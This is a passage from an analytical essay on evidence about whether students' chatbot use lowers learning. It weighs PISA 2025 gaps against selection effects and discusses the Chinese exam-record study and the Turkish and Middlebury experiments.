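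The evidence was thin when students began using chatbots, and much of it still is. Riley cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, only 20 of which produced credible evidence of cause and effect. Riley also cites an analysis that reported large learning gains from AI and drew 400,000 views before its retraction.

The vaccine comparison works better for tools that schools buy than for tools students find themselves. A health ministry can withhold a vaccine until the trials are over, but students could open ChatGPT at home without an education ministry's approval. PISA asked about students' habits, and many of those students may never have used a chatbot at a teacher's request. Schools also use many textbooks and teaching methods that nobody has tested in a trial. Schleicher's argument is a good reason to run trials before buying or recommending a chatbot, but it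 isn't evidence of what the trials would find.

### The calculator reply

People who doubt the harm often point out that students kept learning after earlier tools took over some of their work. Fortune (2026) quotes a combative version of this argument from the technology industry, "So was spellcheck. So was Google," followed by the claim that the world panics whenever technology makes people smarter.

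Research on calculators gives this reply some support. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined the results of 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved their pencil-and-paper skills. In the fourth grade, however, at about age nine or ten, sustained use appeared to hold back average students' basic skills. Taking work away from students may therefore do more harm while they are still learning to do it. This may also apply to 15-year-olds who are still learning to build a scientific argument.

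Researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, accept that calculators and spellcheckers are forms of cognitive offloading, but say that AI "turbocharges" it, according to Fortune. A student using a calculator has to decide which numbers to enter and what to do with them, whereas a chatbot can return a complete answer to the question as the teacher wrote it. An essay published by the AAUP, an association of American university professors, similarly argues that even students who cheated by pasting together results from Google had to engage with the material to some extent.

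Riley's guide for critics of AI in schools, republished by NEPC as *An Illustrated Guide to Resisting “AI Is Inevitable” in Education*, quotes research that distinguishes offloading from "cognitive surrender". Using a calculator for one step of a problem is offloading, whereas cognitive surrender means adopting the AI's judgement as one's own without evaluating it. By this definition, a student can use a chatbot without surrendering to it, so the distinction supports criticism of careless use more than criticism of chatbots in general.

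*Can the Recovery Mechanism Survive AI?* (2026) argues that earlier technologies pushed education towards harder tasks, and that AI may break this pattern. Once calculators could do the arithmetic, teachers could spend more time on problems that calculators could not solve. Chatbots can now attempt most of the harder problems a school might set. Schools can still ask students to work unaided, as they do with mental arithmetic, but they can no longer rely on harder homework to make students think for themselves.

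The reply also depends on students making good use of the time they save, as some do. In a randomised experiment by Reyes, students with access to AI spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information, and their learning gains lasted at least a week.

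## The view that the gap reflects which students use chatbots

The OECD does not claim that chatbots caused the lower scores, and Schleicher acknowledges that struggling students may be more likely to rely on AI. In that case, chatbot users would score lower than non-users even if chatbots had no effect on learning.

Differences between students could produce the gap in two ways. Low attainment may lead to chatbot use, as when a student who can't start an essay asks ChatGPT for a draft. Researchers call this reverse causation, because the low attainment comes before the chatbot use. Or something else may lead to both. For example, a student who cares little about school may learn less in lessons and let a chatbot do the homework. In either case the gap comes from selection, meaning which students are in each group, and not from the effects of chatbots.

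Researchers can sometimes check for reverse causation. The OECD suspects that low-scoring countries banned phones in schools because of their scores. If the bans had lowered the scores instead, scores should have fallen relative to other countries' where bans spread most between 2022 and 2025, but the OECD found no such link. It cannot run the same check on chatbots yet, because the 2025 round was the first to include questions about them.

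*What The PISA Results Really Show Us About Technology And Curriculum* (Juliani, 2026), by an educator who writes about American schools, makes the related argument that classroom technology did not cause the long fall in average scores. It points to Estonia, which has had highly digital schools since the 1990s and ranks sixth in science. But Estonia's schools may do well for other reasons, so selection weakens this argument just as it weakens the case against chatbots.

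### How a gap can appear when chatbots have no effect

Suppose there are only two types of student: stronger ones, who average 520 points in science, and weaker ones, who average 440. Chatbots make no difference to anyone's score. Stronger students make up 80% of non-users but only 45% of daily users. The averages are then:

- non-users: 0.80 × 520 + 0.20 × 440 = 504
- daily users: 0.45 × 520 + 0.55 × 440 = 476

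The gap is 28 points, the same as PISA's gap for drafting, even though using a chatbot changed no student's score. It equals the difference in the share of stronger students (0.35) multiplied by the score difference between the two types of student (80 points).

This example requires weaker students to be much more likely to use chatbots daily. If there were as many daily users as non-users, 73% of the weaker students would be daily users, compared with 36% of the stronger ones. But real students' scores differ by much more than 80 points, so a smaller difference in chatbot use could produce the same gap. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 points, the top half of students average about 160 points more than the bottom half. A 28-point gap would then appear if the top half made up about 59% of non-users and 41% of daily users. In a school with 30 non-users and 30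 daily users, that would mean about 18 stronger students among the non-users and 12 among the daily users, a difference many teachers would not find surprising.

Selection can also work in either direction, which weakens the argument. If it can explain both the lower scores of students who regularly draft with chatbots in Canada and the higher scores of those in Thailand, neither result tests it. A proper test would check whether the Thai students who now draft with chatbots were already ahead before ChatGPT's release.

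### Why adjusting for family background does not solve the problem

The 28-point gap already accounts for students' socio-economic profile. This adjustment works well when family background is the main difference between two groups. For example, on average across the OECD, students whose principals report a lack of digital resources score 13 points lower in science than other students. The gap falls to 2 points after the adjustment, so almost all of it came from differences in family background.

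The OECD found that students who don't use chatbots for schoolwork tend to come from more disadvantaged homes, while more frequent users tend to come from better-off ones. It suggests that some non-users lack devices, a stable internet connection or paid AI tools. Because better-off students tend to score higher, adjusting for family background should widen the gap.

A rough calculation shows how much adjusting for socio-economic status could widen the gap. If socio-economic status accounts for 12% of the variation in scores, one standard deviation on the index corresponds to a difference of about 35 points. If students who draft with chatbots daily were a fifth of a standard deviation better off than non-users, their background alone would put them 7 points ahead. A gap of 21 points before adjustment would then become 28 points after it.

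It is unclear whether this happened. Schleicher's chart of science scores by chatbot use shows only adjusted averages, while the chart for leisure use of digital devices shows both adjusted and unadjusted averages. In addition, the OECD's finding about disadvantaged non-users concerns students who use chatbots for none of the four purposes. Students who never draft with a chatbot are a larger group and may have different backgrounds.

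Still, the direction of the relationship makes it unlikely that chatbot users score lower because they are poorer. The remaining selection argument is that, among students from similar homes, those who struggle at school use chatbots more.

Adjusting for socio-economic status cannot test this view. Two sisters with the same parents and the same possessions at home have almost the same value on the socio-economic index, although one may get top marks while the other has always found school hard. If the struggling sister drafts with a chatbot every day and the other never does, the whole difference between their scores counts towards the chatbot gap, even if it was just as large when they were ten.

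To account for differences between students who use chatbots and those who don't, the OECD would need a measure of each student's prior attainment, such as an earlier test score, which PISA does not have. Earlier scores usually predict later ones much better than family background does.

Data on whether students repeated a year of primary school, which past PISA rounds collected, may be available as a partial substitute. Most students who took the 2025 test had left primary school before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots could not have caused them to repeat a year there. If students who use chatbots for drafting every day had repeated a year more often than non-users from similar homes, that would be good evidence of selection.

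The type of school also matters, but the adjusted scores by frequency of use do not allow for it. Schleicher lists ten countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Türkiye, where differences between schools account for at least half of the variation in performance. Many schools in these countries may admit only higher-achieving students. If the other schools set more work that a chatbot can do, or check it less carefully, their students would use chatbots more and score lower.

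### Help seeking, motivation and curiosity

PISA also asked students about their attitudes to learning, and chatbot users answered differently from non-users. These differences only partly fit the idea that chatbots attract weaker or less motivated students.

The strongest support for this view comes from data on students' motivation. According to the OECD, intrinsic motivation, or wanting to learn for its own sake, is generally highest among students who use chatbots weekly. It is similarly high among those who never use one to summarise or draft, but the OECD does not include students who draft with one daily among the most motivated. For drafting, motivation therefore seems to follow much the same pattern as science scores, with non-users and weekly users ahead of daily users. Some of the score gap could simply reflect differences in motivation.

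Lower scores don't always go with lower motivation. Among students who use chatbots "to help me learn", daily users are about as motivated as weekly users but score lower. A lack of motivation can't explain that difference, but weak attainment could, because a student can be eager to learn science and still find it hard.

The results for help seeking are also mixed. For set tasks, non-users report seeking help more than infrequent users do. This may be one reason infrequent users score so low, since students who rarely turn to a chatbot or to anyone else for help may be less engaged with school. But among chatbot users, weekly and daily users generally seek more help than less frequent users. When the purpose is "to help me learn", they also seek more help than non-users.

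Heavy users therefore do not look like students who have given up. They may seek help because they find the work difficult, which would fit the selection view well. Some may also count using a chatbot as seeking help, in which case their answers about chatbot use and about seeking help partly measure the same habit.

The results on curiosity are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that chatbot users are unmotivated. Students who use chatbots every day report more curiosity than those who use them less often, whatever the task, while the results for non-users vary. The OECD does not know whether chatbots attract curious students or help students become more curious. Either way, the results suggest that if selection explains daily users' low scores, it is more likely because these students struggle than because they are bored.

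Adding motivation to the OECD's regression would not settle whether the gap reflects which students use chatbots. Students filled in the questionnaire at about the same time as they took the test, so their attitudes may be a result of using chatbots. If students lose interest in writing because a chatbot does it for them, the loss of motivation is part of the harm, and adjusting for it would hide that part. A measure of motivation from before they used chatbots would not have this problem.

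### Errors in students' answers

The comparison also depends on students reporting their chatbot use accurately. Some will misjudge how often they use one. Others may not count the AI-written summaries above search results, because the question's example was ChatGPT.

Random mistakes of this sort usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the true gap between daily users and non-users is 35 points, but one in ten students in each group belongs in the other. The reported gap would be 28 points, because each group's average would include scores from students who belong in the other group.

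Careless answers can have the opposite effect, because students who rush the test probably rush the questionnaire too. Suppose 5% of students tick boxes at random and score 100 points below everyone else. If the chatbot question has five possible answers, 1% of all students would pick each one at random. If 10% of the careful students choose a particular answer, the careless ones would lower that group's average by 9 or 10 points. If 30% choose it, the average would fall by only about 3 points.

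Careless answers therefore distort the averages of small groups the most. Students who draft with a chatbot every day are probably a fairly small group, since only 29% of students do so at least once a week. On these assumptions, carelessness could account for several points of the gap.

Some careless students tick the same box all the way down the page rather than answering at random. If they choose "never or almost never", they pull down the non-users' average and make the gap smaller. If they choose the most positive answer every time, they appear to be daily chatbot users who are also very curious and keen to seek help. The OECD's results for daily users look rather like this, so it would be worth checking whether those results hold without the students who gave the same answer to every question.

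Students may also hide their chatbot use. They have less reason to lie in PISA than to a teacher, but they answer the questions at school, and some schools treat drafting with a chatbot as cheating. If weaker students hide their use, they lower the average score of reported non-users, and the true gap is larger than the reported one. If stronger students hide it because they have more to lose, the true gap is smaller.

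### Why selection does not mean that chatbots are harmless

Selection could produce the whole gap, but that doesn't show that it did. This table adds an effect of chatbots to the earlier example. In each row, stronger students average 520 points without a chatbot, weaker ones average 440, and non-users average 504. Only the daily users differ from row to row.

| Stronger students among daily users | Effect of chatbots on each daily user | Daily users' average |
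|---|---|---|
| 80% | −28 points | 476 |
| 57.5% | −10 points | 476 |
| 45% | none | 476 |
| 30% | +12 points | 476 |

PISA measures only the last column, so its data cannot distinguish these cases. In the first row there is no selection, and chatbots cause the whole gap. In the last row chatbots help every student who uses them, but daily users still trail by 28 points because so many of them were already weak students. People who dismiss the gap as "just selection" are assuming the third row, and PISA provides no more evidence for that row than for the first.

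The stable science average since 2022 counts against the first row. The last row requires very strong selection, with weaker students making up 70% of daily users but only 20% of non-users. A smaller effect in either direction, combined with some selection, would fit the PISA results without either problem.

Selection and harm can also reinforce each other, as in the feedback loop that Hong describes. A weak reader who turns to a chatbot because the set text is hard may miss the chatbot's mistakes and fall further behind. If this is common, the harm falls mainly on students who were already behind, and an average for all users would understate the harm to them.

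### What data would separate selection from harm

With the data it already has, the OECD could put all four types of chatbot use into one regression and compare students within the same school, which would remove differences between types of school. It could also compare the gap in reading with the gap in mathematics. If drafting with a chatbot harms students by depriving them of writing practice, the gap should probably be wider in reading. If the students who use chatbots tend to be weak at everything, it should be about the same in both subjects. This comparison would not be conclusive, because students who are weak at reading in particular have the most reason to ask a chatbot for a draft.

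Earlier scores for the same students would help much more. In the hypothetical example, researchers could compare stronger students who use chatbots daily with stronger students who never do. If both groups averaged 520 points at the end, selection would explain the whole gap. If the daily users averaged 510, chatbots would appear to have lowered their scores by 10 points. Countries that keep exam records could make this comparison by linking those records to students' PISA results, ideally using exams from before late 2022. Records of when students used a chatbot would be better still because they avoid the errors in self-reports.

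Following students over time reduces the problem of selection but does not remove it, because students with the same earlier scores may still differ in ways that affect their later ones. A student may have started to struggle since the last exam, perhaps because of illness or a change of teacher, and turned to a chatbot for that reason. The most reliable method is to assign chatbot access at random, so that the two groups differ at the start only by chance.

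## The view that purpose and teaching decide the effect

The OECD favours a third explanation of the gap, that chatbots can help or harm learning depending on what students use them for and what they have been taught about them. In the OECD's press release, Cormann said AI can strengthen learning, but not as "a substitute for attention, effort and understanding". Schleicher calls generative AI "an amplifier", whose effect depends on how well students use it. If this is right, the gap is an average across students whom chatbots help and students whom they harm.

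The main support for this view in PISA is that students who use a chatbot weekly "to help me learn" score about the same as non-users, while those who use one for set tasks tend to score lower. But the view is hard to disprove, because whenever chatbot users do badly, a supporter can say that they used the chatbot badly. To test it, researchers need to know in advance when chatbots are supposed to help. The OECD names two conditions, that the tool is built or used for teaching and that students learn to judge what it produces.

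### General-purpose chatbots and AI tutoring tools

The *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (OECD, 2026), a review of research on generative AI in education, distinguishes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from tools with a teaching purpose. Students with a general-purpose chatbot tend to produce better work, but in several studies they did no better than other students, or even did worse, in exams taken without it. AI tutoring tools tend to produce lasting gains.

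If Ben asks a general-purpose chatbot why the bubbles in the pondweed experiment stopped speeding up near the lamp, it will probably tell him that the plant was short of carbon dioxide. A tutoring tool might ask him what a plant needs besides light, give him a hint if he is stuck, and then have him predict what would happen with more carbon dioxide in the water. Ben gets the same explanation either way, but with the tutoring tool he has to work out part of it himself.

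Older tutoring programs could also ask questions and give hints, but they followed a rigid script. The OECD thinks generative AI can let tutoring programs question students, nudge them and change strategy in ordinary conversation. It also wants developers to base tools on research into learning, design them with teachers and students, and test whether they work. In the OECD's *Foreword* to the PISA results, Schleicher asks for learning platforms that reward reflection. Some of these recommendations are more useful than others to a school choosing a tool. A teacher can check within minutes whether a tool gives hints before answers. It is reassuring if teachers helped design the tool, but that is weak evidence that students learn from it.

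The two kinds of tool are also hard to separate. The OECD credits lasting gains to tools "designed or used" with a teaching purpose, so ChatGPT could qualify if a teacher planned a good lesson around it. In one of the OECD's examples, generative AI can increase students' knowledge or strengthen their arguments during group work if the activity follows what researchers know about learning. This is sensible advice for teachers, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret. If a tool is in the successful group partly because it was used with good teaching, the gains may come from the teaching.

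GovTech's *OECD: Students Produce Better Work With AI, but Learn Less*, a news agency report on the Outlook, also describes American research in which people who learned about a topic from AI risked shallower knowledge than people who used a web search, even when the core facts were the same. People who use a search engine have to choose between sources and put the facts together themselves, which may be what helps them learn.

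The OECD recommends that students develop independent thinking and basic skills first without generative AI, then with educational AI tools, and only then with general-purpose ones. Most students have probably started with general-purpose tools.

PISA cannot test this distinction because its questions did not separate the two kinds of tool. The tie in scores between weekly users and non-users is therefore not evidence for tutoring tools, which need their own trials.

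### Lessons in judging AI-generated information

PISA has more data on the second condition. It asked students how often their lessons included a task that required them to assess the quality of AI-generated information. On average across OECD countries, about six in ten had done this, according to a box in the OECD's chapter on school life. National shares ranged from 31% to more than 80%. Of the students who had done it, 46% did so sometimes, 33% often and 22% very often, so about a third of all students did it often or very often. More students, about eight in ten, had judged online information in general.

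The OECD then compared science scores by how often students used a chatbot "to help me learn" and whether they had these tasks in lessons. Students who had the tasks and used a chatbot at least weekly scored slightly higher than every other group, including non-users. The OECD's press release instead compares frequent users who had such lessons with frequent users who did not. The Star's Bloomberg story reports a similar comparison among daily users. Those whose teachers regularly ask them to assess AI-generated information score 13 points higher, or about two-thirds of a year by the 20-point rule.

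The 13-point difference alone would not show that the lessons change the effect of chatbots. These invented scores give the same difference for two different reasons:

| Hypothetical case | Non-users without lessons | Non-users with lessons | Daily users without lessons | Daily users with lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons help only chatbot users | 485 | 485 | 477 | 490 |
| Students with lessons score higher whether or not they use chatbots | 485 | 498 | 477 | 490 |

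In the second case, the lessons may simply be more common in good schools, and daily users score 8 points lower than non-users whether or not they have had the lessons. Only the first case supports the OECD's view. The results in the box look more like the first case, because frequent users who have had lessons score highest, so the box is better evidence for the view than the 13 points that newspapers reported.

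The press release describes students who "were taught how to assess" AI-generated information, but PISA asked only whether they had been given the task of assessing it. Some of these students may have been told to check a chatbot's answer without being shown how.

The result also covers only general use. Hindustan Times summarised the findings as showing that students' scores fell where a machine wrote the essay, "unless lessons taught them to check it". The OECD did not report this, and its comparison leaves out drafting. A student who checks every fact in a chatbot's essay can still miss the practice of writing one.

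### Whether the 13 points survive adjustment

The 13 points are probably not adjusted for family background. The Star describes the 28-point drafting gap as adjusted, but not the 13 points. The OECD's chart of scores by chatbot use and lessons has no note about adjustment, although the chart just before it does. The title of the underlying table, in the OECD's *Annex B1. Results for countries and economies*, doesn't mention adjustment, but this isn't evidence either way, because the title of the table with the adjusted drafting scores doesn't mention it either.

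Adjusting for family background matters a great deal here, because frequent chatbot users tend to come from better-off homes and better-off students are also more likely to have these lessons. The group that did best in the OECD's comparison is therefore likely to be better off, and some of its lead would appear even if neither chatbots nor lessons had any effect.

Students' own family background would probably not explain all 13 points. If one standard deviation on the socio-economic index corresponds to about 35 points, daily users with lessons would have to be more than a third of a standard deviation better off than daily users without them, which is a large difference between two groups that both use chatbots daily. But the average background of the school could explain some of the rest, and adjustment removed almost all of the equally large gap linked to a lack of digital resources.

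The best reason for doubt is a finding in a footnote to the box. After adjusting for student and school background, the OECD found no average association between science scores and having to judge AI-generated information. It suggests that judging AI output takes both general critical skills and an understanding of how AI systems produce information. A simpler explanation is that the lessons make no difference to science scores.

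According to the same footnote, students who judge online information in lessons do tend to score higher, however often they use chatbots. This resembles the second case in the table and suggests that such tasks are a sign of good teaching or able classes, with no special connection to AI. But the contrast with AI-generated information may be smaller than it looks, because the OECD mentions the adjustment only for the AI result.

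The footnote covers all students, so it does not rule out a benefit for daily users. Suppose a fifth of students use chatbots daily, and those daily users score 13 points higher with the lessons than without them. The average difference across all students would still be zero if everyone else scored about 3 points lower with the lessons, and a difference that small could arise from which classes get them. A 13-point difference is much less plausible for everyone who uses a chatbot at least weekly to help them learn. They make up 46% of students, so the others would have to score about 11 points lower with the lessons than without them.

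The OECD could settle much of this with the data it has. It would need to add the lessons to its regression:

score = *a* + *b* × ESCS + *c* × use + *d* × lessons + *e* × (use × lessons)

In this simplified version, "use" is 1 for frequent users and 0 for non-users, and "lessons" is 1 for students who had the tasks and 0 for the rest. *d* is the difference associated with lessons among non-users, and *e* is how much larger that difference is among frequent users. The view that teaching decides the effect is right only if *e* is clearly above zero. The footnote reports only an average over all students, which combines *d* and *e*.

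Frequent general users who had these lessons scored slightly higher than other students, before any adjustment that the OECD mentions. For now, this justifies testing the lessons in a trial, but not telling parents that the lessons make daily chatbot use safe.

### Unequal access to the lessons

Disadvantaged students are less likely to report having to judge AI-generated information in lessons. On this basis, the OECD's *Executive Summary* warns about "a growing AI divide". The worry is that better-off students will have both better tools and the teaching to use them well, while others get a free chatbot and no guidance.

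Schools may unintentionally widen the divide. In most countries, principals of schools with more advantaged students report being better prepared for digital teaching. Digital preparedness also fell overall between 2022 and 2025. Of the aspects PISA measured, principals' ratings of their teachers' skill in using digital devices in lessons fell in the most education systems. The OECD thinks generative AI may have contributed to the overall decline by giving teachers one more thing to learn.

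On the present evidence, equal access to the lessons would do little to close the gap in science scores. Even if the lessons raised the score of every student who took them by the full 13 points, and 70% of advantaged students had them compared with 50% of disadvantaged students, unequal access would add less than 3 points to a gap of 85. If the footnote is right about the average, it would add nothing. There are other reasons to want equal access, since believing an invented medical claim can harm a student whatever their PISA score.

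### What the OECD wants schools to teach

The OECD wants these lessons to build AI literacy, which means knowing roughly how AI systems work, when to use them and how to judge what they produce. Schleicher recommends starting with the AI literacy framework that the OECD developed with the European Union. Its 2025 draft covers four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Managing AI includes deciding which tasks to hand over, the decision that matters most if offloading is the danger.

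Schleicher also wants governments to set clear guidelines on when, where and how schools should use AI, covering the right age for it, academic honesty and data privacy. Teachers would need substantial training. In the OECD's 2024 survey, only 37% of lower secondary teachers had used AI in their job, so many would be teaching students to judge a tool they had not used at work.

Most students already accept the principle behind these lessons. Across the OECD, 83% agree that they should check information from one source against other reliable sources, and those who agree tend to score higher in science. But 37% believe both that they should check sources and that they should put common sense ahead of scientific studies. Schleicher worries that these students will accept a chatbot's answer because it sounds sensible. This is plausible, but the questions were about science and information in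 general, and PISA did not observe anyone checking a chatbot's answer. The OECD plans to test media and AI literacy directly in the 2029 round.

### Whether moderate users are just more organised

Moderate users may get good results because they are organised, rather than because of how often they use chatbots. A student who plans their homework may ask a chatbot for help once or twice a week, while one who leaves everything to the last minute may need it every night. The organised student would score higher even if neither used a chatbot, and telling the other to use it less would not make them organised.

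The OECD also found that weekly users are generally among the most motivated students, and that moderate use of other digital devices for learning goes with a similar advantage. Moderate use may therefore be a sign of a certain kind of student and have little to do with AI.

The OECD's defenders can reply that purpose matters as well as frequency. For general use, weekly users score as well as non-users, but for drafting they tend to score lower. If being organised explained everything, weekly users should compare equally well with non-users whatever the purpose. This supports the OECD's case only a little, because the students who never draft with a chatbot are not the same group as those who never use one to help them learn, and they may be more organised.

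They can also reply that schools can teach students to be organised. Only 37% of students say they often plan their approach to studying. Schleicher reports that the link between curiosity and setting goals is stronger where teachers give more support, on average across the OECD and in 38 education systems. But he also warns that simply telling students to set goals does not automatically raise their performance, and in more than two dozen systems students who set goals do not score higher. If planning is what matters, schools should teach it, and a rule about using chatbots once or twice a week would achieve little.

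PISA asked students about planning, so the OECD could compare weekly and daily users who plan equally well. If the weekly users still scored higher, the objection would be weaker, though the two groups might differ in other ways. The OECD's better reply is that its advice is also based on the studies in the Outlook, some of which tested students after taking the chatbot away.

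## Whether chatbot use itself lowers exam results

Chatbot use can explain part of the PISA gap only if it leaves students knowing less than they otherwise would. To test this, researchers need the earlier scores that PISA lacks, a comparison group of similar students who did not use chatbots, and a later test that everyone takes without AI. The comparison group shows how scores would have changed without chatbots, since exams get harder or easier from year to year. The later test must be taken without AI because a chatbot can raise a homework mark without adding to what the student knows.

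### A Chinese county's exam records

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) had all three. The researchers followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, aged about 12 to 18, at nine schools in a county in central China. These students made up 90% of the county's secondary enrolment.

The local education bureau supplied 30 months of results from monthly closed-book exams, along with marks and completion times for weekly homework. It also supplied results from the Zhongkao and Gaokao, the entrance exams for senior high school and university. In June 2025, teachers sent students a survey asking when they had first used generative AI, and told them to check the registration dates in their apps. The share who had used it rose from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80%. Most used general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, most often for mathematics.

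The researchers compared changes in scores, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose students who start using AI in January average 100 in December and 82 in June, while students who never use it go from 100 to 102. The users' average falls by 18 and the others' rises by 2, so the estimated effect is −20. Because only the change matters, a student who has always been weak doesn't make chatbots look harmful. This removes the lasting differences between students that PISA's adjustment for family background misses.

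The method assumes that both groups' scores would have moved in parallel without AI. Nobody can check this for the months after students took up AI, but in the months before, the two groups' averages stayed within about 0.2% of each other. In this county, the strongest third of students were slightly more likely to take up AI than the weakest third, whereas the selection view predicts that struggling students would take it up more.

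### Better homework and worse exams

In the six months after students started using AI, their homework marks rose by 18% and their time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45, but their marks in the monthly exams fell by 20%.

Strömberg and colleagues could not see what students typed into a chatbot, so they inferred from speed whether students had outsourced their homework to it. Because students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, the researchers counted anything faster as outsourcing and anything under 45 minutes as full outsourcing. By the 45-minute limit, 34% of AI users fully outsourced their homework, rising to 50% among those who had used AI for more than five months. By the 50-minute limit, the shares were 58% and 81%. The fast workers got homework marks about as high as a chatbot would earn on similar questions, but very low exam marks.

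Riley applied the 50% figure to all students in *The 50 Percent Problem*, but limited it to AI users in a later article for Education Next. About 80% of students had taken up AI, so at most about 40% of all students can have fully outsourced their schoolwork to it.

Some users kept spending 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment, and they did about as well in exams as students without AI who took equally long. Their marks before they took up AI had been close to average, so they were not simply the best students. But few users kept up long hours. Strömberg told Riley that only four of the students who had used AI for more than five months ever spent over 65 minutes. The comparison suggests that a chatbot need not harm students who still do the work, but gives little sign that it helps them in exams.

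Losses also grew with use. Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5% in the monthly exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. The strongest third of students lost 24% and the weakest third 16%.

Marks fell by 27% in social sciences, 22% in science and mathematics, 17% in English and only 9% in Chinese. If lost writing practice were the main problem, Chinese should have been among the worst affected. Students in the county seem to have lost more by having chatbots do their science problems than their essays. PISA's most quoted result is about drafting, so it may not reflect the kind of use that most harms science scores.

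### What the 24% and 18% falls mean

The most widely reported results are falls of 24% in the Zhongkao and 18% in the Gaokao, measured as percentages of the average mark. If the average is 70 out of 100, a 24% fall takes a student to about 53. The falls equal 1.5 and 1.3 standard deviations, several times the effects that education researchers usually find.

The two figures apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years before the exam, when few of their classmates had. In both exams, the average user scored 5% to 7% lower than students who did not use it, or 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations given the spread of marks in the study.

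The study's reported declines of 24% and 18% apply only to the earliest AI users, but Riley reported them in Education Next as declines in overall student performance. The mistake is easy to make because the study's abstract gives both figures without this qualification. The researchers estimate that by June 2025 AI had lowered the average monthly exam mark of all students in the county by 9.9%. For the entrance exams, a loss of 5% to 7% among the 78% of candidates who used AI comes to about 4% or 5% across all candidates.

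Standard deviations can also be misleading here. Strömberg and colleagues averaged each student's marks over seven to nine subjects, and good marks in some subjects often offset bad marks in others. The averages vary only about half as much between students as marks in a single subject, so the same loss looks about twice as large in standard deviations. The 20% fall in monthly exams is 1.4 standard deviations of the all-subject average, but the 22% fall in mathematics is 0.84 standard deviations of mathematics marks. The single-subject figure is fairer to compare with a PISA science score.

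### How far to trust the Chinese results

In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls the effect "extraordinarily large" and suggests that other events may account for part of it. In some parts of China, many parents move away for work and leave their children behind. A child whose parents leave may start using AI and fall behind in school in the same month, and a difference-in-differences estimate would then include the decline as an effect of AI.

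Strömberg and colleagues reply that family upheaval would also affect students without AI, yet only five of those students saw their results fall by more than 20% within six months. That rules out family upheaval as the main cause of a 20% average fall, though smaller shocks could still have contributed.

Loss of interest in school is harder to rule out. It can't by itself explain the higher homework marks, because a bored student working without help should get lower ones. But a student who loses interest might hand the homework to a chatbot and also stop listening in class, and the study's estimate of AI's effect would include the harm from both. This would help explain why exam marks fell by 20% when students saved only 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, about 5% or 6% of their total study time. The researchers suggest that homework is unusually valuable practice and that students probably outsourced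 other schoolwork too. Both are plausible, but the study measured neither.

Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, notes that students reported their own AI use, that the platform measured homework time only indirectly, and that little is known about the quality of the exams. These points can be partly checked. A student who misremembers might date their first use of AI to the month their marks fell, but the platform's records, which don't depend on memory, show homework getting faster from about the same time. Teachers write the monthly exams for their own schools, but marks in exams shared by the whole county fell by a similar 23%.

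The entrance exam results are weaker evidence than the monthly ones because each student sits these exams only once and the researchers could not compare earlier trends. But outside experts set and mark the papers, and candidates have a strong incentive to try.

The penalty may also be shrinking. Five months after students took up AI, it fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025. Students and teachers may have adapted, or the chatbots may have become better at explaining. The study gives strong evidence that outsourcing homework lowered exam marks in this county, but it is much less certain that the losses would be as large in a country where homework and exams are less alike.

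### The Turkish experiment

Random assignment controls for both family upheaval and lost interest. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal PNAS in 2025, reports an experiment that used random assignment in a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, from about 50 classrooms, took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023.

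One group practised without a chatbot. Another had GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in an ordinary chat window. A third had GPT-4 with instructions to give hints based on teachers' advice and to withhold the answers. All three then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives these results, each compared with the group that had no chatbot:

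| Group | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 giving hints | 127% more | no different |

Bastani and colleagues think students with the ordinary version used it as a "crutch" and practised less for themselves. These students did not notice that they had learned less. The hints prevented the harm, but the students who received them did no better on the test than those who practised alone, even though they had solved more than twice as many problems.

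The experiment gives clear evidence of cause, but only over a very short time. Students practiced and took the test in the same 90-minute session, so the results do not show what happens over a school year. The chatbot was also preloaded with the practice problems, so getting answers from it was easier than it would be at home. Strömberg and colleagues think this is why the Turkish students did worse immediately, while students in the Chinese county did only slightly worse in their first month.

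GPT-4 is also an old model. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so they would mislead students less often, but students would also have less reason to check an answer or work it out again. It is hard to say which effect matters more.

The 17% fall and the 22% fall in mathematics in China agree mainly in direction, although Strömberg and colleagues present them as similar. Both are percentages of the average mark, which depends on how hard the test is. A loss of 5 marks is 17% if the average is 30, but only 7% if the average is 70.

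### An American experiment that found a gain

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with ordinary ChatGPT. In the experiment, 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on their topic. Some were randomly assigned to a group that could use AI, and the rest could not. Everyone then took a short test without help, and another a week later.

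Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the same day and 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher a week later. They also wrote better essays in the second session, when nobody had AI. About 70% of the students with access used AI, most often to have a concept explained.

The researchers used the chat logs to class 61% of the users as working with the AI, 9% as having it do the work for them and 27% as doing both. Those who had it do the work handed in better essays at first but showed no advantage a week later. This fits the view that the effect depends on what students use the chatbot for, but 9% of the users is only about seven students, and they chose for themselves how to use it.

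Riley dismisses the experiment as unlike the way most students use AI. The objection has some merit, because the students were supervised for a fixed amount of time and had little to gain by finishing early. At home, a student who gets an answer in two minutes can stop working. But the Turkish students also worked in supervised sessions, so anyone who rejects the American result for this reason should be equally wary of the Turkish one.

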